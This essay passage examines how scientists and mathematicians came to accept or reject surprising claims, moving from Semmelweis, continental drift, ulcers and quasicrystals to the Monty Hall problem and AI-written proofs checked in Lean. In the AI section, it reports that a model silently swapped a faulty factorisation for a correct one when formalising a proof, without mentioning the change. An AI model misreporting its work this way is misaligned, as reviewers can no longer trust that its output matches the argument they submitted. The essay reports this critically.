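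Other objections were poor even at the time. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, argued that the traces of matter under a doctor's fingernails were too small to kill anyone, although doctors had known since the first smallpox inoculations that a trace could infect a person. The American obstetrician Charles Meigs, whom *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* quotes, asked why a contagion should harm only women who had just given birth, but Kolletschka's death was a counterexample. Although Klein wanted better evidence, he protested when Semmelweis's ally Josef Skoda proposed a commission to examine the evidence. The ministry intervened, and the commission never started work.

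The critics had a stronger case against Semmelweis's wider doctrine. He held that decaying organic matter caused every case of childbed fever, and he eventually defined the disease by this cause. Carl Braun, his successor as assistant, listed infection from corpses 28th among 30 possible causes, so he could easily recommend chlorine while attacking the doctrine. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, calculate that from April 1849 to the end of 1853 the First Clinic had 66 more deaths than Semmelweis's average rate would have produced. A return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,200 more. They infer that the washing continued. Lynøe and colleagues believe it became half-hearted, and cite the First Clinic's 9.1% mortality in 1854. That year is outside Jadraque and Carter's period, and mortality was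 also high in the Second Clinic (6.2%), so neglect in the First Clinic explains at most part of the 1854 figure.

Reception elsewhere was mixed. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, an American notice of 1852, called Semmelweis's evidence "overwhelming". His doctrine gained acceptance only with germ theory, and doctors generally agreed on a cause only after Louis Pasteur found chains of bacteria in patients with childbed fever in 1879, 14 years after Semmelweis died.

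People now use the phrase "Semmelweis reflex" for the automatic rejection of evidence that contradicts established belief. It fits Levy and Meigs better than the Paris editorial, which raised a standard statistical objection. Dana Tulodziecki goes further in her 2013 article *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, arguing that his rejection is puzzling only if one assumes he was an excellent reasoner. Kadar and Croft dispute her account of how his theory developed, but they agree that contemporaries objected to his proof. Motives other than logic probably mattered too. Accepting the claim meant admitting that doctors had killed thousands of patients, and Semmelweis was being used in a struggle between Klein and the younger professors.

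### Wegener and continental drift

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America look as if they would fit together, and he showed that the two continents matched in many other ways. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, occur only in Brazil and southern Africa. Glaciers had scraped rocks of about the same age in South America, Africa, India and Australia, which was hard to explain unless those lands had once lain together near the South Pole. Most geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk. Wegener replied that a land bridge could not sink, because continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser material below.

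Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along. The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak to drive a continent through solid ocean floor. Critics also had reason to distrust Wegener's only direct measurement, a series of longitude readings that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many metres a year. Greenland actually moves about a thousand times more slowly.

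But Jeffreys had shown only that Wegener had the wrong cause for continental drift, though many geologists took this as proof that the continents had not moved. Geologists had accepted ice ages long before anyone could explain what caused them. Some critics of drift hardly argued from evidence. The American geologist Rollin Chamberlin, writing after a 1926 symposium on drift in New York, repeated a colleague's complaint that if Wegener was right, geologists would have to forget 70 years of learning and start again.

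The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected continental drift partly because they disliked Wegener's method. They had learned to weigh several hypotheses against one another, and he wrote like an advocate for one. She finds the popular explanation, that drift failed for lack of a mechanism, too simple, since the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested by the end of the 1920s that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents. Drift always had supporters outside the United States, among them Alexander du Toit of South Africa, who crossed the Atlantic in 1923 to compare the rocks himself and came home more convinced.

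Magnetic evidence eventually won the argument for continental drift. Lava takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, so old rocks record where the magnetic pole lay in relation to them. In the 1950s Keith Runcorn, Edward Irving and others in Britain used rocks of different ages to trace the apparent path of the pole. The paths from European and North American rocks differed, but they roughly coincided if the Atlantic had once been closed. Many geologists remained unconvinced, reasonably, because a rock's magnetism can change over hundreds of millions of years.

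The sea floor provided a cleaner test. Around 1960 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge reasoned that, because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the floor should carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge. The stripes on one side should mirror those on the other, and their widths should match the intervals between reversals, which other scientists were dating from lava on land. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian, had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a ship's survey of a ridge in the South Pacific, which showed that the stripes on the two sides were almost perfect mirror images.

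In Bayesian terms, the survey had an enormous likelihood ratio, because hardly anything except a spreading sea floor would produce such a pattern. Most specialists changed their minds within a couple of years, before they agreed on what moves the continents. This was more than half a century after Wegener's first lectures and well after his death in 1930. Jeffreys's objection had also lost much of its force by then, since the continents turned out to move with the ocean floor rather than plough through it.

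### Marshall, Warren and the ulcer bacterium

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Marshall, a young doctor, joined him two years later. They examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in everyone who had an ulcer in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. They proposed that the bacterium caused ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid.

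Medical students had long learned the rule "No acid, no ulcer", which PLOS Blogs' *Pylori Story #1* traces to Dragutin Schwarz. Many gastroenterologists also believed that nothing could live in a human stomach. Marshall recalled, in Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers*, that to them, blaming ulcers on a germ "was like saying the Earth is flat". The stomach is not sterile, and microscopists had reported bacteria in it many times before 1950. But a 1954 search of more than a thousand biopsies found none, and doctors remembered that result. Nobody yet knew how the bacterium survived. According to Hektoen International, a medical history journal, it breaks down urea into ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it, and burrows into the mucus on the stomach wall.

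Even critics who accepted that the bacteria were there could ask whether they had caused the ulcers or had merely settled in damaged tissue. This was a good question in 1984, since most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer, and drugs that suppress acid did heal ulcers, although the ulcers tended to come back. It was also hard to answer in the laboratory, because Marshall and Warren had only mice to work with and the bacterium did not infect the mice.

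That July, Marshall therefore drank the bacterium himself. The Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* describes him swallowing the contents of two petri dishes, stirred into beef broth, "quickly, like a shot". He developed gastritis within days. He did not develop an ulcer, and his was a single case, though popular accounts often treat the experiment as proof. It did show that the bacterium could infect and inflame a healthy stomach, which refuted the idea that it only infected tissue that was already diseased.

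Treatment trials did more to change minds. In a trial that Marshall, Warren and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of the patients who still carried the bacterium and 21% of those who no longer did. In a 1993 Austrian trial, patients took an acid-suppressing drug with either antibiotics or a placebo, and ulcers recurred in 8% of those given antibiotics and 86% of those given the placebo. In 1994, 11 years after Marshall and Warren's first letters in *The Lancet*, a panel of experts at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium.

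Calling this ostracism is a stretch, and the American doctor Kimball Atwood has argued that the story of a persecuted genius is a myth. He says that a leading journal published the claim early, other laboratories soon looked for the bacterium and found it, and doctors then waited for the trials that any claim about treatment should pass. Most of the delay was the time needed to run those trials. Atwood gives little attention to some real hostility. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia refused to let Marshall present his early results, and the official responsible later compared himself to the manager who turned down the Beatles. Walter Peterson, one of the American sceptics, recalled in a Good Morning America report that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Marshall called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

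Expertise in the wrong subject may have made Marshall's claim harder to accept. When he spoke at a conference on related bacteria in Brussels, microbiologists began looking for the organism while many gastroenterologists scoffed, according to *Delayed Gratification*, a history in a student research journal. The sociologist Bernard Barber lists this kind of specialisation among the reasons scientists resist discoveries. The microbiologists had no theory of acid to defend, and they had less at stake if the claim was false because they would not be prescribing the antibiotics.

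### Shechtman's forbidden crystals

The textbooks defined a crystal as a solid in which one arrangement of atoms repeats at regular intervals in every direction. This limits the symmetries it can have. Suppose a flat repeating pattern looks the same after a rotation through an angle θ. The rotation must carry every point of the repeating grid onto another grid point, so with positions counted in steps along the grid, it can be written as a two-by-two table of whole numbers. The numbers on the table's main diagonal always add up to 2 cos θ, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. This is true for rotations of 60°, 90°, 120° and 180°. For 72°, the rotation that leaves a regular pentagon looking the same, 2 cos θ is about 0.62, so no repeating pattern can have fivefold symmetry. The same restriction holds in three dimensions.

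In April 1982 Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist on leave at the US National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed sharp spots, as they do with a crystal, but the spots lay in rings of ten. He wrote "10 Fold" in his notebook, followed by three question marks.

Crystallographers had an ordinary explanation for the pattern, called twinning, in which several normal crystals grow together at angles and their combined pattern can imitate a forbidden symmetry. Twinning was the right thing to suspect, and Shechtman checked for it by narrowing the beam to tiny regions and tilting the sample. He found no trace of separate crystals. By his account, the head of his research group told him to reread a textbook and later asked him to leave the group. A first paper was rejected, and the result appeared only in November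 1984, with Ilan Blech, Denis Gratias and John Cahn as co-authors.

The theorem about repeating patterns is true, but scientists had wrongly assumed in addition that only a repeating arrangement could produce sharp spots. In the 1970s the British mathematician Roger Penrose had found sets of tiles that cover a plane in an orderly way without ever repeating, and Alan Mackay, a London crystallographer, showed in 1982 that such a pattern gives sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. Weeks after Shechtman's paper, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of solids with this kind of non-repeating order, which they named quasicrystals.

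Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel prize for his work on the chemical bond, rejected this until his death in 1994. In 1985 he argued in *Nature* that Shechtman's alloy consisted of twinned cubic crystals with a very large repeating unit. As other researchers made better measurements, he proposed new structures, including one in 1987 with 820 atoms in the unit. Shechtman has often repeated Pauling's remark that there were no quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists. The twinning hypothesis was worth considering in 1985, when the available grains were too small for the X-ray methods that crystallographers trusted most. By 1987 laboratories had grown larger and better specimens, the X-ray pictures showed the forbidden symmetry, and most crystallographers were persuaded. Pauling could still find some cubic structure to fit the data, but only because a unit with hundreds of atoms can be adjusted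 in so many ways.

Most of the field had taken about three years from publication to accept the discovery. Examples in *Scientific Dissent* (2021) by Ernest Hook, an emeritus professor of public health at Berkeley, suggest a lesson about trusting eminent scientists rather than about Pauling's character. Pauling also proposed a three-stranded structure for DNA, which other scientists rejected at once because it contained elementary mistakes, and he championed huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which failed in trials at the Mayo Clinic. A scientist who judged new claims by whether Pauling backed them would have been wrong about the discovery, the structure of DNA and vitamin C.

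### Three quick verdicts

Scientists sometimes accept a surprising claim almost at once. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, reported signs that a ceramic began to lose its electrical resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. The record had stood at about 23 degrees since 1973, and few physicists would have looked for a better material among ceramics. Bednorz and Müller put the word "possible" in their paper's title. By the end of the year groups in Tokyo and Houston had made their own samples and confirmed the effect, and early in 1987 a related material lost its resistance at 93 degrees. The two men won the Nobel prize that autumn. In this case, physicists accepted the result without an agreed explanation of why the material behaved as it did.

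Scientists took up cold fusion just as quickly but rejected it. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Physicists objected that fusion on the claimed scale should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone in the room. Hook notes that the claim attracted immense attention and that many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, even though the chemists had published too few details. Almost all of them failed, and most of those that reported success later withdrew their reports. A small group of believers still publishes on the subject.

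No one really championed the third claim. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva had reached its detector in central Italy about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The physicists said they could not find their mistake and asked others to look for it. There was already evidence against the result. When astronomers saw a star explode in 1987, its neutrinos had reached the Earth a few hours before its light, as the ordinary theory of exploding stars predicts. If those neutrinos had outrun light by the same proportion as OPERA's seemed to, they would have arrived about four years early. However, they carried much less energy than OPERA's and might have behaved differently.

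OPERA repeated the measurement that autumn with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got the same result. This ruled out an error in the timing of the pulses, but the repeat used the same equipment. Early in 2012 the team found that a badly connected optical cable had delayed a timing signal. A different detector in the same underground laboratory then measured a normal speed.

Critics of the two false claims argued much as critics of the true ones had, saying that the result contradicted well-tested physics or that an ordinary fault had probably produced it. Klein's natural variation, Pauling's twinned crystals and the loose cable were all explanations of the same type, but only the cable was correct. An objection can therefore be worth raising and still turn out to be wrong, but someone who had learned from the cases of Semmelweis and Wegener to ignore such objections would have believed in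 cold fusion.

Ease of replication seems an obvious explanation for why some verdicts came in months and others took decades.

| Claim | What an independent test required | Time until most specialists agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramic superconductors (true) | A furnace, common oxides and a cold bath | Months |
| Cold fusion (false) | An electrolytic cell and good heat measurements | Months |
| Fast neutrinos (false) | A second detector on the same beam | Under a year |
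| Quasicrystals (true) | An electron microscope, then larger crystals | About 3 years |
| Ulcer bacterium (true) | Trials that followed patients for a year | About 11 years |
| Infection by doctors' hands (true) | Thousands of births, then germ theory | Over 30 years |
| Continental drift (true) | Magnetic surveys of the ocean floor | Over 50 years |

The pattern is strong, but part of it depends on what counts as a replication. Other laboratories could reproduce Shechtman's diffraction spots soon after he published, and Pauling disputed only what the spots meant. Doctors confirmed within a few years that ulcer patients carried the bacterium, but kept arguing about whether it caused the ulcers. In both cases, replication settled the observation, but settling the claim required a test that could distinguish between two explanations of that observation.

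Hand-washing is a harder case, since any hospital could buy chlorine. But the results were hard to interpret. In a maternity clinic with 100 births a year and a true death rate of 3%, a year without any deaths would happen by chance about one time in twenty, even if each death were independent of the others. Childbed fever came in outbreaks, which made years without deaths more common. Vienna's hospital was one of the few large enough for the effect to be clear.

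Replication also can't explain everything in the table. The slow cases are mostly old ones, from periods with fewer scientists and worse instruments. Money and prestige drew hundreds of laboratories to superconductors and cold fusion within weeks, while matching rocks in Brazil and Africa offered no comparable rewards. Seven cases are too few to separate these influences. Ease of testing does plausibly explain how quickly scientists reached a verdict for or against a claim, since they rejected cold fusion about as quickly as they accepted superconductivity.

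### What famous cases leave out

People remember the first four cases because the claims proved correct. They tend to forget those who were ridiculed for wrong theories, and there were many wrong theories of childbed fever. Doctors at the time blamed the disease on the weather, on patients' embarrassment at the presence of male students, and on fear. One theory was that a priest frightened patients to death by ringing a bell as he walked through the First Clinic on his way to the dying. Semmelweis tested this by asking the priest to take another route without ringing the bell, and mortality did not change.

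One of Hook's more recent examples is the biologist Peter Duesberg, who insisted that HIV does not cause AIDS, even after blood banks began screening for the virus and cases among transfusion recipients fell sharply. The South African government followed his advice for a time, and Hook attributes more than 300,000 avoidable deaths to that decision. Books about neglected geniuses such as Semmelweis rarely mention cases like this, in which sceptics were right to reject an unorthodox claim.

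Hook defends the sceptics even where they were wrong. He thinks scientists may reasonably set aside a claim that they cannot connect to accepted knowledge until somebody finds further support for it, and he counts the early doubts about ulcers as reasonable. The chemist Michael Polanyi took this view of his own work. Other scientists had rejected a theory of his that later proved correct, and he thought they had been right to do so, because journals that published every implausible paper would publish too many bad ones. This is a serious argument about what a journal should print, but it is less convincing as an excuse for not examining a claim at all, which is closer to what happened to Skoda's commission. It also leaves open how many true claims scientists should be willing to miss.

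Hindsight distorts the cases in a second way. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told the outcome judged that it had been more likely from the start than those who were not told. Readers of the Semmelweis story also know how it ended. Because they know about bacteria, they see the low mortality of early 1847 as a detail that needs explaining, while Klein saw it as evidence that the fever could subside on its own.

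People who were later proved right also shape the historical record. Much of the traditional story of Semmelweis comes from his own book, in which he accused Braun of letting hundreds of women die. Jadraque and Carter found that Semmelweis had compared his own best year with Braun's whole period. In each man's best year, mortality was about 1.3% under Semmelweis and 1.2% under Braun.

Selection can hide experts' mistakes as well as their successes. A true claim that nobody takes up after its author dies will look like nonsense until someone else rediscovers it. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, may have worked out the cause of ulcers well before the Australians Marshall and Warren did, according to Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors. He treated patients with antibiotics from the late 1950s but could not persuade a medical journal to publish his results, and the Greek authorities fined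 him. He ran no controlled trial, so his critics had grounds for doubt. He died in 1980, and almost nobody would count his rejection as an error today if Marshall and Warren had not happened to study the stomach too.

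## Mathematical claims that could be checked

Settling Lykoudis's claim about ulcers required a controlled trial, which takes years and money. A reader can check a short proof in an afternoon, or test a claim about a game of chance with three paper cups. If slow testing explains most of the delays in accepting correct claims in medicine and geology, experts should seldom reject a correct mathematical claim for long. They still reject some, usually without checking them.

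### The Monty Hall problem

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's question now known as the Monty Hall problem, after the host of the game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door, shows her a goat, and offers to let her switch to the last closed door. Vos Savant said she should switch, because switching wins two times out of three.

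In the Monty Hall problem, switching doors wins about 200 games out of 300, although most people think the car is equally likely to be behind either closed door. The contestant's first choice is right in about 100 games, and switching then loses. In the other 200 or so, the car is behind one of the two doors she did not choose. The host has to open the one with the goat, so the car is behind the door he leaves closed, and switching wins.

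Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose she chooses door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, so the probability is 1. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, so the probability is 1/2 if he picks at random. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 in favour of door 2. Doors 1 and 2 were equally likely at the start, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of door 2.

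The calculation depends on the host's rule, which the contestant cannot see from the doors:

| What the host does | Chance that switching wins after he shows a goat |
|---|---|
| Always opens an unchosen door that he knows hides a goat | 2/3 |
| Opens an unchosen door at random and happens to show a goat | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only when the first choice was right | 0 |

In the second row, the random host reveals the car in 100 of the 300 games, and switching wins half of the remaining 200. The magazine column did not specify that the host must always open a door and offer a switch. In 1991, Hall showed the reporter John Tierney how a host without that obligation could make every switch lose.

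Few critics raised this objection. Vos Savant received about 10,000 letters, nearly 1,000 of them from people with doctorates. She said that almost all the critics whose letters she read had understood the game as she meant it and insisted that the chances were even with two doors left. At one point, 92% of the letters from the public and 65% of those from universities were against her. People who agree with a columnist seldom write in, so these figures overstate how many readers were wrong. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, scolded her for spreading mathematical ignorance and later wrote again to apologise.

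Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century, reportedly made the same mistake. His friend Andrew Vázsonyi recalled telling him the problem in 1995. Erdős said that switching made no difference, and a decision tree did not change his mind. He accepted the result only after Vázsonyi simulated the game on a computer, and he complained that he still did not see the reason for it. The mathematician Ronald Graham explained it to him a few days later.

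Experiments give a better idea of how common the error is. In 2004 Bruce Burns and Mareike Wieth reviewed 13 studies of the standard problem and found that between 9% and 23% of people switched, with an average of about 15%. In 2010 Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder had students play 200 rounds of a version with lights instead of doors. The students switched in 57% of the early rounds and only 66% of the last ones. Pigeons that played for food switched 36% of the time on the first day and 96% after a month.

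The students had enough evidence. Switching loses a third of the time, so a few games show little, but after about 50 games the results will typically favour a two-thirds chance of winning over an even chance by 20 to 1. Herbranson and Schroeder suggest that the students matched how often they switched to how often switching won, which is a poor strategy when one option always has better odds. The pigeons also had far more games to learn from.

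### Four mathematicians

When a mathematician claims to have proved a famous conjecture, specialists often already believe the conjecture but find it implausible that this person has a proof. Vos Savant's critics, by contrast, rejected the result itself. Most claims to have proved a famous conjecture are false. A German prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, opened in 1908, drew 621 attempts in its first year, all of them wrong.

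In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German radio engineer and schoolteacher, published a proof of a conjecture by Carl Friedrich Gauss about factorisation. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we include √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Gauss had conjectured, in effect, that factorisation stays unique for only nine such square roots, the last of them √−163. By 1934 other mathematicians had shown that there could be at most one more, and Heegner claimed to rule it out. His paper was hard to read and seemed to depend on an unproved statement in an old algebra textbook, so number theorists set it aside. After Heegner died in 1965, Alan Baker and Harold Stark independently proved the theorem. When Stark and others reread Heegner's paper, they found it essentially correct, with a gap that was easy to fill. Experts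 had not disputed his result, but they had rejected his argument, mostly without studying it closely, and his obscurity probably made that easier.

In 1984 Louis de Branges of Purdue University announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, which dates from 1916. The conjecture concerns functions that map the inside of a circle into the plane without sending two points to the same place. If such a function is written as z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …, the conjecture says that the size of the nth coefficient is at most n. Mathematicians had proved this only up to n = 6. Most of the colleagues de Branges approached did not work through his proof, because he had previously announced important proofs that turned out to be wrong and this one came at the end of a book manuscript of nearly 400 pages.

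That spring de Branges went to Leningrad, where a seminar spent weeks on the argument, confirmed it and found a shorter version. One member, Isaak Milin, had a particular interest in it because de Branges's method proved a stronger conjecture that Milin had made. The American doubters had sensibly used de Branges's record to judge what was worth reading. He later claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but specialists have not accepted it.

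Roger Apéry's audience doubted individual steps. At a conference in Marseille in June 1978, Apéry, then 61, said he could prove that the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, which mathematicians call ζ(3), is not a fraction. Hardly anyone doubted the result, but nobody had proved it in the two centuries since Leonhard Euler studied such sums, and Apéry's elementary method looked unlikely to succeed. He presented a series of strange identities and reportedly said, when someone asked where they came from, that they grew in his garden. One of his claims was that this rule produces only whole numbers if it starts with 1 and 5:

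n³bₙ = (34n³ − 51n² + 27n − 5)bₙ₋₁ − (n − 1)³bₙ₋₂

The next terms are 73 and 1,445, as anyone with a pocket calculator could confirm. It seems absurd that every term is a whole number, because each step divides by n³. If the same rule starts with 0 and 6, it gives a second sequence aₙ, and the ratio aₙ/bₙ approaches ζ(3) quickly. At n = 2 the ratio is already 1.202055, while ζ(3) is about 1.202057.

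The proof depends on that speed. If ζ(3) were a fraction, multiplying the positive difference bₙζ(3) − aₙ by a suitable whole number would clear the denominators and leave a positive whole number. But the difference shrinks about 34-fold at each step, while the multiplier grows only about 20-fold on average. Their product eventually falls below 1, which is impossible for a positive whole number, so ζ(3) cannot be a fraction. Henri Cohen, Hendrik Lenstra and Alfred van der Poorten worked through the details that summer, and Don Zagier supplied a missing step. Cohen presented a complete proof in Helsinki in August, ending about two months of disbelief.

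Ramanujan sent Hardy formulas without proofs in January 1913. Two other Cambridge mathematicians had reportedly returned his work without comment, which suggests they were judging an unknown clerk rather than his results. M. J. M. Hill in London had looked at some of it and replied with encouragement, but pointed out errors in how Ramanujan handled infinite series.

Hardy began with the results. He recognised some formulas as known, and managed to prove others with more effort than he had expected. A few continued fractions defeated him completely. One of them was

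1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = [√((5 + √5)/2) − (√5 + 1)/2] · e^(2π/5)

Hardy later wrote that such formulas had to be true, since otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". This is an argument about a likelihood ratio. A brilliant mathematician might well have found a formula like this, while a crank would almost never produce one that fitted so well with the results Hardy could confirm. In the source-reliability model, an unreliable source had only a tiny chance of making this particular claim. Hardy also considered fraud, and reasoned that great mathematicians are more common than swindlers of such skill. A numerical check also supports the formula, since both sides come to 0.998136 and a random expression would match to six decimals about once in a million tries.

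Hardy's inference justified confidence in Ramanujan, but it didn't prove every claim in his letter. One of them, a supposedly almost exact formula for the number of primes below a given size, was wrong. Hardy invited Ramanujan to Cambridge and kept asking him for proofs.

These four cases leave out the false proofs that experts accepted. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map. Mathematicians believed it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. The theorem was true, which may have made the flawed proof easier to accept.

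### Proofs written by AI

Mathematicians now receive far more claims from language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, than Hardy received by post. The companies behind these models have a mixed record. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

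A later claim was surprising and correct. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, one of the company's models found an infinite family of better arrangements. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

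Few results get that much attention, so formal verification has become very important. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a precise computer language, usually Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the permitted axioms. A reader does not have to trust or even understand the author. If the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps and no added assumptions, a successful check makes the formal theorem about as certain as anything in mathematics.

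On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that it can. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working in parallel, produced the proof about 88 hours after the project began. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

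NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians mostly thought the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper is not written for humans". Formal acceptance will take longer, because the institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad agreement among mathematicians before it considers a prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it will not claim the money.

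The Lean check does not cover the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and finds that they differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. The written proof may still be right at these points, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say otherwise, but the Lean check is not evidence that it is.

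They also show how such a mismatch can arise, using the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the code has many chances to repair or replace a faulty argument, and Lean's check does not detect such changes.

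This is a reason to doubt the written paper more than the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The weak point of a theorem checked in Lean is its formal statement. Lean confirms that the code proves this statement, but people have to decide whether it matches the claim made in English. Small conventions in Lean can change what a statement means. For example, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 2 minus 3 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

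Even a faithful statement can be narrower than the headline. OpenAI proved the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. This is one of the official ways to solve the problem, but it does not show whether solutions can break down without an outside force.

The two jobs were almost completely separate for another OpenAI claim. On 26 October the company said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the strict mathematical sense. This is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean formalisation,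 which is about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Many AI-written results have no Lean proof. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says they came from OpenAI's test of an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems and include claimed solutions to several famous ones, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

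The first errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting statements or clarifying assumptions in others. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the true error rate because nobody had carefully read most of the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

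Experts have confirmed far less than OpenAI has released, partly because the manuscripts take so long to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He considered seven relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. The first mathematicians Ramanujan wrote to may have reacted similarly. But Hardy's inference that no one could have invented Ramanujan's formulas if they were false is weaker here, because a language model can easily produce strange and sophisticated formulas whether or not they are true.

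A machine-checked proof should carry more weight, but how much more depends on the formal statement, especially when the theorem is surprising. Another of the claims of 26 October was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that every algorithm for a certain kind of logic puzzle needs a running time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true, and hundreds of papers build on it. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи* reports that OpenAI had a Lean version of the disproof within a day, and that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, will lead an outside check with Ryan Williams.

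Suppose false claims of this kind come with a valid Lean proof 2% as often as true ones, because somebody misstated the theorem. A computer scientist who initially gave the disproof a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct should still think it is probably wrong after seeing such a proof. If specialists read the definitions closely enough to cut that 2% to 0.001%, the probability that the disproof is correct rises to 99%. Nobody knows how often theorems are actually misstated, but reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof.

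## Records of journals, funders and careers

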